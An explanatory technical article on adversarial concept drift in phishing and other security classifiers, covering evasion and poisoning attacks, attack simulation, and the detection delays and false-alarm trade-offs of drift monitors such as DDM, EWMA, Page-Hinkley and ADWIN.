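# Adversarial concept drift: detecting and repairing accuracy lost to attacks that change the data

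## Concept drift, attacks on classifiers and what a monitor has to work with

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a machine-learning model receives. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, learns from examples collected up to some date and works only as long as new inputs resemble them. Spam, card fraud and malware change from month to month, so classifiers that deal with them become less accurate. In adversarial drift, people deliberately change the data to make a deployed classifier fail. Defenders can respond with many of the methods developed for ordinary drift, such as monitoring incoming data, checking whether accuracy has fallen and retraining the classifier, but attackers can study those methods too.

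A phishing filter makes a convenient example. A phishing page poses as a bank, a webmail service or a shop so that visitors type in their passwords or card numbers. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts the number of phishing sites reported between April and June at 1,069,681, with 425,808 in June alone. (APWG is an industry association that collects such reports.)

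A phishing filter reduces each web page to a list of numbers, called features, such as the length of the address, the age of the domain and whether the page has a login form. It uses these features to predict a label, "phishing" or "legitimate". According to *PhreshPhish* (2025), which introduced a large dataset of phishing pages, operators commonly run such filters either in real time, to keep users off harmful sites, or offline, to help compile blocklists. The filter labels each page as it arrives, and this sequence of pages is called a data stream.

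### Real and virtual drift

Write $X$ for the features of a page and $Y$ for its true label. At any moment some joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ describes how often each combination of features and label turns up. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, call this distribution the concept, and drift has occurred when the distribution at one point in the stream differs from the distribution at an earlier point. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, split it into two factors:

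$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$$

$P(X)$ is the distribution of pages in the stream, which an operator can estimate from unlabeled pages. $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that a page with given features is phishing, and estimating it directly requires true labels. A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is real drift. If only $P(X)$ changes, the drift is virtual.

Virtual drift can lower a classifier's accuracy, despite its name. Suppose that 10% of pages have a login form, and that the filter labels 70% of those correctly and 99% of all other pages. Its overall accuracy is 96.1%. Now let login pages grow to 40% of the stream while every kind of page stays as likely to be phishing as before. Accuracy falls to 87.4%, only because more of the stream consists of login pages, which the filter labels less accurately.

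Real drift can do more harm. Suppose 30% of the login pages on a free hosting service are phishing, so the filter calls them all legitimate and is correct for 70% of them. Then phishers move in, honest users leave, and the phishing share rises to 80%, which cuts the filter's accuracy on these pages to 20%. If the number and appearance of the pages stay the same, the features alone won't reveal the change. Real drift can also improve accuracy. If the phishing share rose from 60% to 90%, a filter that called all these pages phishing would become more accurate.

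So we can't tell from the type of drift whether accuracy has fallen. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, apply the same distinction to phishing detection and note that when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, the expected error can rise or fall. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the connection between real drift and a model's loss "rather vague" and dependent on the kind of model. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, say more firmly that defenders must tackle real drift as soon as it appears, while virtual drift matters because it can set off false alarms and cause needless retraining. The login-page calculation is an exception to this otherwise reasonable rule of thumb.

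Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven terms for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, including "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "concept drift", but other writers use "concept drift" for any change in $P(X,Y)$. Virtual drift is also called "covariate shift" and "data drift".

### How fast the data change

Drift has a start $d_s$ and an end $d_e$, both positions in the stream, and a width $w = d_e - d_s$.

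In sudden drift the width is zero, as when every phisher switches to a new page template overnight. In gradual drift the old and new templates circulate together, and the new one takes a growing share. Cerqueira and colleagues simulate this by drawing the sample at position $t$ from the new concept with probability $(t - d_s)/w$, so a quarter of the way through the transition a sample has a one in four chance of being new. In incremental drift a single template changes a little each week, and the pages halfway through look like neither the first version nor the last. Recurring drift brings back an earlier concept, as when fake tax-refund pages return every spring, and an operator who kept the old model can reuse it.

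Korycki and Krawczyk give separate formulas for incremental and gradual drift, but the two describe the same data if the random number in the gradual formula is uniform. In incremental drift, each sample comes from a blend of the old and new distributions, $(1-\alpha)D_0 + \alpha D_1$, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1. In gradual drift, each sample comes from either $D_0$ or $D_1$, chosen at random, with the probability of $D_1$ rising in the same way. These are equivalent because drawing from a blend of two distributions means picking one of them at random and drawing from it. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) records a debate over whether the two kinds differ at all, and answers that incremental drift can be a random mixture but need not be. It only requires that each step take the data further from the old concept and closer to the new one. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*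 (2026) distinguishes them most clearly: in incremental drift the parameters of a single data-generating process shift slightly at each step, and in gradual drift two separate processes coexist.

Gradual drift is harder for a defender to catch than sudden drift. Cerqueira and colleagues injected both kinds into seven real-world datasets and ran 14 detectors on them. Most of the detectors scored lower on gradual drift.

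*Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) tested a phishing detector on 3,000 benign sites and 3,000 phishing sites that were active in January 2026. The detector was trained on data nearly five years older, and its performance dropped by about 10%. Some of that drop may come from the change of data sources rather than the passage of time. The loss is modest for five years, but attackers targeting a particular filter could cause a much larger one within hours.

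### Evasion and poisoning

Attackers can target a classifier at prediction time or through the data it learns from. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. For example, a phisher changes a page until the filter lets it through. This leaves the model unchanged. In a poisoning attack, someone plants data that the model will later learn from, which corrupts the model and its predictions, even on pages that the attacker never touched. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, also sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen.

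Repairing the damage from evasion can expose a model to poisoning. An attacker cannot poison a static model after deployment, because its operator trains it once and never updates it, but evasion lowers its accuracy over time. Retraining on recent pages restores that accuracy, but an attacker can plant malicious examples among those pages. Korycki and Krawczyk describe two results of such poisoning in a stream. The model may adapt to a change that never happened, or adapt too slowly to a real one.

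### Several models instead of one

Many operators run an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions they combine, for instance by majority vote. An ensemble is only useful if its members differ. Builders can give each member different features, as Sethi and Kantardzic did when they trained 20 decision trees, each on a random half of the features. They can also give each member a different sample of the training data. With neural networks, they can vary only the initial weights, the random numbers from which training starts. The resulting models can agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones.

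An ensemble is useful for detecting drift because its members' predictions can be compared. Suppose one member of the phishing filter relies on the web address and another on the page layout. If phishers change only the layout, only the second member's predictions change. The two members then disagree on more pages than before, and the operator can count those disagreements without knowing any page's true label.

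### Why not just measure accuracy?

Because accuracy needs true labels, and these cost money and arrive late.

True labels come from an oracle, the field's term for whoever supplies them on request, usually a human expert. *PhishLumos* (2025) took its labels from JPCERT/CC, Japan's national computer emergency response team, whose analysts verify each reported phishing address by hand. The data covered 6,020 addresses over a little more than two years, whereas a million new phishing sites can appear in a single quarter.

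Sethi and Kantardzic estimated the cost of labelling a different stream, tweets screened for hate speech. Twitter carried an estimated 500 million tweets a day at the time, so labelling 0.5% of them would require 2.5 million labels. A crowd worker labelling ten tweets a minute for twelve hours would label 7,200. At $1 per 50 tweets, the job would take about 350 workers and cost $50,000 every day. These are 2017 estimates, and an operator today might use a large language model instead. However, the labels would then be that model's predictions, and an attacker can try to fool it as well.

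Estimating a filter's accuracy doesn't take 2.5 million labels. If the filter is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 900 pages gives its accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point, however long the stream is. This works when both classes are common. But if one page in a thousand is phishing, 900 random pages contain about one phishing page, and the operator learns almost nothing about how much phishing gets through. Finding 900 phishing pages by random sampling would take around 900,000 labels, or $18,000 at the crowd-work price. Checking only the pages the filter flagged is far cheaper, but it misses the phishing pages that got through, which matter most.

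Then there is the wait. Cerqueira and colleagues call the time it takes to obtain a label the verification delay, and say that where it is considerable, monitoring performance is impractical. If analysts need three days to confirm a page, today's accuracy figure describes the filter as it was three days ago, and a phishing campaign may be over by then. (Their own benchmark assumes that labels arrive at once, a simplification they acknowledge.)

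### Judging a monitor

A monitor that can't rely on a steady supply of labels has to infer drift from other evidence, and it will make mistakes. Detection delay is the number of samples, or the time, between the start of a drift and the alarm. A missed drift is one that raises no alarm within the delay the operator will accept. The labelling rate is the share of the stream for which the operator obtains true labels.

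Researchers count false alarms in two ways. Cerqueira and colleagues count any alarm that falls outside an acceptable window around a known change in the data. Sethi and Kantardzic count an alarm as false if labels then show no significant loss of accuracy, even if the data did change. A defender who cares about accuracy has reason to prefer the second count. Average detection delays can also mislead, because they often leave out the drifts that the monitor missed. A monitor that catches only the most blatant changes can therefore look very quick.

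Most monitors boil down to a number that fluctuates and a threshold that sets off the alarm. Suppose the readings scatter independently around their usual mean in a normal distribution, the alarm sounds when a reading strays too far in either direction, and a drift moves the mean by 2.5 standard deviations. Then:

| Alarm threshold (standard deviations) | False alarms per 1,000 readings without drift | Average readings until the alarm, once drift starts | Drifts missed if three readings are allowed |
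|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317 | 1.1 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 46 | 1.4 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 33% |

Lowering the threshold speeds up detection and reduces missed drifts, but causes more false alarms. Real readings often overlap and so aren't independent, which changes the size of these effects but not their direction. Averaging over more pages reduces both kinds of error, since four times as many independent pages halve the noise, but the operator then has to wait for the pages to come in.

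Sethi and Kantardzic ran several monitors on a stream of 11,055 phishing and legitimate pages, each with a threshold of two standard deviations. The static model was 86.9% accurate. Retraining guided by a true label for every page raised accuracy to 92.9%. A monitor of the input features raised four alarms, two of them false, and reached 92.8% with 21.3% of pages labelled. Their own monitor, which tracks the share of pages on which the classifier is uncertain, raised one true alarm and reached 90.8% or 91.7%, depending on the version, with 5.3% of pages labelled.

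They present this as a win for their method, which did use fewer labels. But each alarm required 500 labels, so the feature monitor used only 1,500 more and finished one to two points higher. Those extra labels would cost $30 at the crowd-work price for tweets. Security analysts cost more, and a bigger stream would need more labels, but an operator who loses money on every missed phishing page might well accept the extra expense. Nobody knows where the drifts in this dataset are, so the detection delays can't be calculated. The tracker with full labels found two drifts and their monitor found one, which hints that their monitor missed one.

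### From signal to retraining

The monitor computes a signal from the incoming pages and raises a drift alarm when the signal crosses the threshold. The alarm means only that drift is suspected. The next step is drift confirmation. In Sethi and Kantardzic's procedure, the oracle labels the next batch of pages, and the operator compares the filter's accuracy on them with the accuracy measured during training. If accuracy has fallen by more than the allowed margin, the operator retrains the filter on the newly labelled pages and resets the monitor's reference values. Otherwise, the filter stays as it is and the labels are not used.

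Some detectors raise an alarm in two stages. Korycki and Krawczyk describe a warning, after which the system starts storing recent samples and training a replacement model in the background, and a later drift signal, after which it switches to the replacement. This saves time when the drift is real, but it also lets an alarm change the model without a separate check on newly labelled pages, so an attacker who can trigger the alarm can get the model replaced. Even with a confirmation step, the attacker can still increase labelling costs by triggering alarms. Sethi and Kantardzic raise this danger when they warn against overly reactive monitors in security.

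## How an attack changes the data a classifier sees

Web pages would change even if nobody filtered them, but an evasion attack adds a change that happens only because the filter exists. Phishers find out which pages it blocks and send different ones. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia described the same behaviour in malicious software, which "constantly evolves so as to defeat detection", in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (2012). They noted that earlier work on malware classifiers had assumed that the malware population stayed the same.

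### Three marks of adversarial drift

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three properties that distinguish adversarial drift from other concept drift. Only the malicious class changes. The change depends on the deployed model, because attackers study it before they try to evade it. The attackers want the model to fail, so the change matters only if the model's performance drops.

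The oldest of these ideas is that the drift depends on the model. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) pointed out that an attacker who has worked out a classifier's decision boundary, the border between the inputs it accepts and rejects, can choose inputs that it will misclassify. The error rate rises as more inputs arrive in the misclassified region. The paper also listed drift among the "potentially detectable side effects" of an attack, but did not define adversarial drift. *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) then treated it as a special kind of drift.

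In a toy example from Sethi and Kantardzic, adapted here to phishing, the drift depends on the model being attacked. Suppose that every legitimate page sits on an old domain and links mostly to itself, written as (1, 1), and that phishing pages do neither, (0, 0). If the filter checks only the age of the domain, phishers need old domains but can leave their links alone, so their pages move to (1, 0). If the filter requires both properties, their pages have to move to (1, 1), where these two features no longer separate them from legitimate pages. The operator therefore has some influence over the drift, but not full control, because a phisher who copied a real bank's page in both respects would end up at (1, 1) against either filter.

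The legitimate class can change as well as the malicious one. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in network security as permanent and only "partly adversarial", affecting attacks and background traffic at the same time. Attackers can also manipulate legitimate inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong. This is one way to mount what Barreno and colleagues call an availability attack, which causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. A phishing filter that blocked real banks, for example, would soon be withdrawn. The idea that only the malicious class changes fits evasion better, because phishers who want their own pages let through don't need to alter anyone else's.

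The condition that performance must drop is also debatable. Baqazi's *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, a set of course slides on the 2013 paper of the same name, defines adversarial drift as changes designed to evade the classifier immediately "or to make future evasion easier". An attacker who is still testing the filter has already started a drift under this definition, but not under Sethi and Kantardzic's. Their definition is the better guide to retraining, because a filter that still works needs no repair, but it excludes the testing stage, when a warning would be most useful.

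### How much accuracy an attack costs

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the stream before the attack, $P_{\text{attack}}$ the distribution of the attack samples, and $a$ the share of the stream that they make up. The attacked stream is a mixture:

$$P_a = (1-a)\,P_0 + a\,P_{\text{attack}}$$

This is the same blend that describes incremental drift, except that the attacker now controls $a$. A static model's accuracy on the mixture is an average with the same weights. If it scores $A_0$ on the old data and $A_{\text{attack}}$ on the attack samples, then:

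$$A(a) = (1-a)\,A_0 + a\,A_{\text{attack}}, \qquad \text{loss} = a\,(A_0 - A_{\text{attack}})$$

If a filter is 98% accurate on ordinary pages but attack pages always get through, its overall accuracy falls to 88.2% when attack pages make up 10% of the stream.

That calculation assumes that the attack pages are added to normal traffic. Phishers may instead replace the pages they would have sent anyway, which keeps the malicious share of the stream the same. The mixture still holds if $P_{\text{attack}}$ describes the whole stream, including legitimate pages, after every phisher has switched, and $a$ is the fraction of phishing pages that have switched so far. The loss in accuracy is then $m\,a\,(c - c')$, where $m$ is the malicious share, $c$ is the filter's accuracy on the old phishing pages and $c'$ is its accuracy on the new ones.

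In a balanced stream, half the pages are malicious. Suppose the filter correctly classifies all the legitimate pages and 96% of the phishing pages, for an overall accuracy of 98%. If all the phishers switch to new pages that get past the filter, accuracy drops to 50%. If this happens halfway through the stream, the average over the whole stream is (98 + 50) / 2 = 74%. Sethi and Kantardzic ran almost exactly this test on synthetic data, with 20,000 samples and an attack that began after the first 10,000. Their static model averaged 74.2%.

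The same arithmetic predicts their results for a longer test, in which five attacks followed one another over 100,000 samples. Assume that the model starts out with the same accuracy $q$ on both classes and that every attack sample evades it. One attack at the halfway point gives an average of $0.75q$. In the longer stream the first attack begins after 10,000 samples. If the static model never recovers, its average is $0.1q + 0.9(q/2) = 0.55q$. Working out $q$ from the first test gives a prediction for the second:

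| Dataset | One attack, reported accuracy | Implied accuracy before the attack | Five attacks, predicted | Five attacks, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2% | 98.9% | 54.4% | 55.1% |
| Mouse movements, human or bot | 74.3% | 99.1% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 91.9% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Digits, 0 or 8 | 71.9% | 95.9% | 52.7% | 52.9% |

The predictions are all within one point, which suggests that nearly every simulated attack sample went undetected and that the static model stayed inaccurate after the first attack. This also means the fall in accuracy to about 50% comes mostly from the decision to make half the stream malicious.

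In a more realistic stream, where attacks are rare, the same failure would barely lower overall accuracy. If one page in a thousand is phishing, a filter that misses every phishing page loses at most 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a drop in performance therefore requires a different measure. For their tests on unbalanced streams, Sethi and Kantardzic switched to the F-measure, which combines the share of malicious samples that the model catches with the share of its "malicious" verdicts that are correct.

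### Is it real drift or virtual drift?

An altered phishing page is still a phishing page, which suggests that evasion changes only $P(X)$ and so is virtual drift. Likewise, in the notation of Baqazi's slides, each instance $x$ has a true label $c(x)$ that doesn't depend on time, and only the probability of encountering $x$ changes. The slides call this "population drift".

A filter classifies pages by their features, and two different pages can have identical features. Suppose 900 pages share the same features and all of them are legitimate. Phishers then alter 300 of their own pages to have those features too. The probability that a page with those features is malicious rises from 0 to 300 / 1,200 = 0.25. This is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, and therefore real drift, even though no page's true label has changed.

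The 300 pages could also land in a region that used to be empty. The change is then mainly in $P(X)$, because without earlier pages there was no $P(Y \mid X)$ to change. The filter still assigns a label to this region, extrapolated from its training data. If the label is "legitimate", all 300 pages get through.

Both versions cause 300 errors, but only the second is easy to repair. Retraining with a few labels from the formerly empty region will change that region's label to "phishing". In the shared region, three pages in four are still legitimate, so "legitimate" is still the best label, and changing it would replace 300 errors with 900. Retraining on the same features can't help there, however many labels the operator buys. Korycki and Krawczyk advise tackling real drift as soon as it appears, but in this example retraining can fix only the virtual drift, which is the change in the formerly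 empty region.

(The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If letting a phishing page through costs more than three times as much as blocking a legitimate one, then it's cheaper to block the whole region. And if the phishers sent more than 900 pages there, "phishing" would become the more accurate label. Either way, the filter would then block 900 legitimate pages.)

Some writers use "concept shift" for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, but Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give it an unrelated meaning in *What's Pulling the Strings?*. For them, a concept is a human-readable property, such as the white fur of a kitten in a picture, and a concept shift is a mismatch in such properties between a model's inputs and its outputs. They state that they don't mean concept drift.

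### Where the attack samples land

Whether an operator can notice an attack and repair the damage depends largely on where in the feature space the attack samples end up. There are three cases worth separating:

| Attack samples land in | Does the share of uncertain predictions rise? | Can retraining on the same features help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's uncertain region | Yes | Usually |
| A region where the model is confident but legitimate data are absent | No | Yes |
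| The same region as legitimate data | No | No |

A classifier's uncertain region lies around its decision boundary or, for an ensemble, wherever the members disagree. If a phisher changes a page as little as possible and stops as soon as the filter accepts it, the page will probably fall in this region, with some features of a legitimate page and some of a phishing page. The monitor that Sethi and Kantardzic proposed in 2017 counts the samples in the uncertain region.

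Attackers who want to stay hidden have a reason to change more features at once. If they change enough, the filter accepts the page with confidence and the number of uncertain cases doesn't rise. The attack samples may still differ from every legitimate page, in which case a retrained model could separate the two, but an uncertainty monitor gives the operator no reason to retrain. In Sethi and Kantardzic's 2018 tests with a single attack of this kind, their earlier monitor raised no alarm on any of the four datasets.

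In data nullification, attack samples overlap legitimate data so closely that the existing features can't separate them. Sethi and Kantardzic, who take the idea from Kantchelian and colleagues, attribute it to attackers learning enough about the training data to imitate legitimate samples perfectly. The region with 900 legitimate and 300 phishing pages is a small example. Retraining fails, and newly labelled attack samples can do harm because they put contradictory labels on the same feature values. To recover, someone has to examine samples by hand, find a new feature that separates attacks from legitimate data, and collect data for it.

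Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that operators should try to prevent data nullification even if this makes evasion slightly easier. They object to the usual advice, which is to use as many informative features as possible so that attackers have more to imitate. Such a model, they argue, also reveals more about legitimate data to anyone who tests it patiently. In the toy example, the filter that requires both properties is harder to evade, but a successful attack on it leaves the operator nothing to retrain with. The filter that checks only domain age is easier to evade, but the link feature then exposes the attack. The simpler filter is therefore the better choice only if the operator notices the attack quickly and repairs the filter. If the model is static, the operator accepts easier evasion without ever using the features that would allow recovery.

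The damage that data nullification does to a phishing filter is probably not very permanent. A phishing page has to collect passwords and pass them to the attacker, so it must differ from a real bank's page somewhere, even if none of the filter's current features captures the difference. The two kinds of page overlap only in the filter's description of them, and a better description can separate them. Fake reviews are a harder case. *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse* uses a pair of app-store reviews to show that even people struggle to tell fake from real, because bad actors try very hard to look like genuine users. If human experts can't separate the two classes, the labels they supply for retraining will also be unreliable. A new feature would then have to come from outside the text, perhaps from the account's history.

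### Simulating an attacker

Researchers usually test drift methods on recorded or generated streams that contain a known change. These streams can't test adversarial drift, because the change has to depend on the model under test. For example, the phishers whose pages appear in a recorded dataset were reacting, if at all, to the filters in use at the time. A researcher can train a new filter on the first half of the recording and run it on the second, but the phishers in the second half won't respond to the new filter or to any retraining of it.

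Research on attacks often alters the inputs but doesn't account for change over time. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) notes that researchers have studied drift and robustness to attack extensively, but mostly separately, and that how the two interact is still poorly understood. The paper measures robustness on more than a decade of Android apps, sorted by year, in three situations: the model trains and runs on apps from the same year, it runs on apps from another year without an update, or it retrains on everything collected so far.

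Sethi and Kantardzic built a simulator, AP-Stream, that attacks whatever model the defender deploys and outputs the resulting samples as a stream. (AP stands for Anchor Points, their earlier method for simulating attacks on a classifier whose inner workings the attacker can't see.) AP-Stream first trains the defender's model on an ordinary labelled dataset. The legitimate samples in the stream always come from that dataset, while the malicious ones change in two phases.

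In the first phase, the attacker probes the model by submitting trial samples and observing only whether the model accepts or rejects them. To avoid attention, the simulator mixes these probes into the original malicious samples at a rate of 5%. Before the second phase, the simulated attacker discards samples that seem likely to fall in the model's uncertain region. The attack then begins, and all malicious samples come from a pool built using the probe results.

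On the phishing dataset, where half the stream was malicious, probing began at sample 10,000 and the attack at sample 30,000. Accuracy hardly moved during the probing, then fell rapidly once the attack began. If 5% of the malicious samples are probes, they make up only 2.5% of the stream, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

An operator might catch the probing by looking for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary, as Barreno and colleagues suggested, though they expected this to work only against naive attackers. Sethi and Kantardzic reply, in effect, that an attacker who faces a very sensitive monitor can lower the blending rate. A lower rate slows the probing. At 5%, the attacker sends 500 probes over 20,000 samples, or 1,000 if the 5% refers to the whole stream. At 1%, sending the same number takes 100,000 samples. A sensitive monitor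 may therefore delay an attack without ever detecting it, if the operator can tolerate the false alarms.

AP-Stream is a reasonable answer to the problem with recorded data, but its drift is cleaner than drift in practice. A single attacker controls all the malicious traffic, so every malicious sample is of the new kind once the attack phase begins. On a real phishing filter, thousands of independent phishers would find the weakness at different times, or not at all, so the change would be more gradual. AP-Stream also keeps the legitimate class fixed, so no ordinary drift hides the attack or sets off false alarms. Both simplifications make the defender's task easier. A third makes the attacker stronger than a real one, because the simulator generates feature values rather than web pages, and a working phishing page with those values might not be possible.

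Because the attack depends on the model, two defenders with different models face different streams, which also complicates comparisons between their defences. If one ends up with higher accuracy, it may have a better monitor, or it may have faced an easier attack because of its model.

### One altered page and a sustained campaign

Drift is a change in a distribution, so an evasion attack that consists of a single page isn't drift. One page among 10,000 makes $a$ equal to 0.0001 and lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 points. Korycki and Krawczyk call isolated random changes in a stream "blips" and say that a drift detector should ignore them. An attacker's page isn't random, but a monitor that tracks only the stream's overall statistics can't distinguish it from a blip.

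Drift detection does not protect against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. A fake login page aimed at one company's finance department may do more damage than a thousand generic ones, but it will not change the statistics that drift detection monitors. To defend against that kind of attack, the operator has to make the filter harder to evade or inspect pages individually.

A sustained campaign does change the distribution, but it has to be large enough to detect. Suppose the operator could get true labels for 500 consecutive pages, and the filter is normally 98% accurate. It will make about 10 errors, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the normal error count, it takes roughly 10 successful attack pages in every 500, or 2% of the stream, to trigger it. With 5,000 labelled pages, it takes about 30, or 0.6%. A smaller campaign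 can continue for a long time without triggering the alarm, and on a stream of a million pages a day, 0.6% is 6,000 pages.

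## Detecting drift from errors or from input features

Counting the errors in 500 labelled pages is a simple way to monitor drift. But the operator has to wait for all 500 labels, and if an attack starts halfway through the batch, the earlier pages make the rise in the error rate look smaller. Most error-rate monitors update a running figure after every labelled page. They differ in how they treat old results, which strongly affects how quickly they react to an attack.

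### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which many later monitors modify. Suppose a filter has been wrong on a share $p_i$ of the first $i$ labelled pages. DDM computes the standard deviation of that share,

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

and remembers the values of both numbers, $p_{min}$ and $s_{min}$, from the moment when their sum was lowest. After each page it applies two rules:

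$$\text{warning: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{min} + 2s_{min} \qquad\qquad \text{drift: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{min} + 3s_{min}$$

DDM uses the two-stage alarm that Korycki and Krawczyk describe, except that it waits for the drift signal before training a new model on the pages stored since the warning. If the error rate falls back before that signal, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

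DDM's two rules are looser than the 95% and 99% confidence levels that Gama and colleagues assign to them. The $s_i$ on the left of each rule is usually close to $s_{min}$, so the error rate only has to rise by about one standard deviation for a warning and two for a drift alarm. DDM also repeats the check after every page, which makes false warnings and alarms more likely.

Take a filter that has been wrong on 5% of 1,000 labelled pages. Then $s_{min}$ is 0.0069 and the drift level is 0.05 + 3 × 0.0069 = 0.0707. Now an attack makes the filter wrong on half of all pages. After 30 more pages it has made 65 errors in 1,030, so $p_i$ is 0.0631 and $s_i$ is 0.0076. Their sum just reaches the drift level. The warning comes after about 15 pages. (This and the later examples use the average number of errors. In a real stream, luck would move the alarm in either direction.)

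If the same attack comes after 10,000 quiet pages, the alarm takes 97 pages instead of 30. A long history has two opposing effects. It pins down the filter's normal error rate more precisely, so a smaller rise is enough to trigger the alarm. But $p_i$ is an average over the whole history, so each new error also moves it less. With $n$ quiet pages, the required rise is about $2s_{min}$, or $2\sqrt{0.0475/n}$, and each attack page contributes about $0.45/n$. Dividing the first by the second gives the delay:

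$$k \approx \frac{2\sqrt{0.0475\,n}}{0.45} \approx 0.97\sqrt{n}$$

The delay therefore grows with the square root of the number of labelled pages seen before the drift. After a million such pages, it would be about 970 labelled pages. An operator who labels 1% of the stream would see 9,700 pages before collecting even 97 labels, and would still have to wait for the analysts to supply them.

Gama and colleagues' tests could hardly have revealed this problem, because each concept in their artificial streams lasted only 1,000 samples. Many of the changes were also drastic. In one stream, the two classes swapped places, and DDM cut a decision tree's final error rate from 49% to 8%. On the same stream, DDM cut the error rate of a perceptron, a much simpler model, only from 12.6% to 11.5%. DDM raised no alarm on census data collected at a single point in time, which is some evidence that it doesn't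 constantly raise false alarms.

### Forgetting old results

One remedy is to cap the history, as the Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM) does by periodically recalculating DDM's statistics from recent samples. Haug (2022), in *module change_detection.tornado.rddm*, documents an implementation that by default caps a concept at 40,000 samples and uses a lower drift level than DDM. By the same arithmetic as before, its delay in the phishing example would be at most about 120 labelled pages.

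Another remedy is to give old results less weight. An exponentially weighted moving average updates its estimate $z$ of the error rate after each page,

$$z_t = (1-\lambda)\,z_{t-1} + \lambda\,e_t$$

where $e_t$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. The alarm sounds when $z_t$ exceeds the normal error rate by $L$ standard deviations. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, a survey that also tests 15 detectors, cite 0.2 as a suggested value for $\lambda$. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) gives a typical range of 0.15 to 0.25.

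With $\lambda = 0.2$ and a normal error rate of 5%, the standard deviation of $z$ settles at 0.073. If $L$ is 3, the alarm level is 0.27. A single error raises $z$ from 0.05 to 0.24, and a second error straight afterwards raises it to 0.39. Two errors in a row therefore set off the alarm, no matter how long the filter has gone without an error before them. But a filter that is wrong 5% of the time makes two errors in a row about once every 400 pages even without an attack.

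The operator can choose $L$ to get a tolerable number of false alarms. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, designed their monitor to keep the rate of false alarms constant over time, which they say many existing methods didn't allow. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework* mentions 200 to 370 readings between false alarms as a common target. At that rate, an operator who labels 1,000 pages a day and takes a reading after each would get three to five false alarms a day.

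The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running total of errors instead of an average. After each page it adds $e_t$ and subtracts the normal error rate plus a tolerance. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest value so far by a set threshold. With a normal rate of 5% and a tolerance of five percentage points, an error adds 0.9 and a correct prediction subtracts 0.1, so the total tends to fall while the filter works normally. If the error rate jumps to 50%, the total rises by 0.4 per page on average, and with a threshold of 10 the alarm comes after about 25 pages. But an attack that raises the error rate only to 9% stays within the tolerance. The total keeps falling on average, so only a chance run of errors would trigger the alarm.

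ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, decides for itself how much of the past to keep. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare users from having to guess how fast their data would change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and splits it into an older part of length $n_0$ and a newer part of length $n_1$, at many different points. If the error rates of the two parts ever differ by more than

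$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}$$

it signals drift and drops the older results. The parameter $\delta$ controls how willing it is to risk a false alarm. (Khan and Sadaoui call $m$ the harmonic mean of the two lengths, but strictly it is half of that.) Because ADWIN can compare the attack pages on their own with everything before them, a long history doesn't dilute them.

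The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) handles a long history worse than DDM. It tracks the number of samples between consecutive errors and computes the average of these distances plus two standard deviations. EDDM gives a warning when this sum falls below 95% of its highest value so far, and signals drift when it falls below 90%. The threshold is a fixed percentage, so it doesn't tighten as the history grows, and the detection delay grows in proportion to the history.

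The table shows how many labelled pages each method needs after an attack begins, if the filter's error rate was 5% beforehand and ADWIN's $\delta$ is 0.01:

| Monitor | Errors rise to 50%, after 1,000 quiet pages | Same, after 10,000 | Errors rise to 10%, after 1,000 quiet pages | Same, after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 30 | 97 | 394 | 959 |
| EDDM | 32 | 312 | 190 | 1,880 |
| ADWIN | 33 | 38 | no alarm | about 4,500 |

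ADWIN is clearly the best of the three against a massive attack after a long quiet period, and the worst against a mild one. Its threshold comes from a bound that holds for any error rate, which makes it very conservative when errors are rare. The methods produce false alarms at different rates, so a shorter delay in the table doesn't make a monitor better overall. For example, EDDM's delay of 190 comes from a threshold that can easily be crossed by chance, because the average distance between errors still has a standard error of about 14% after 50 errors.

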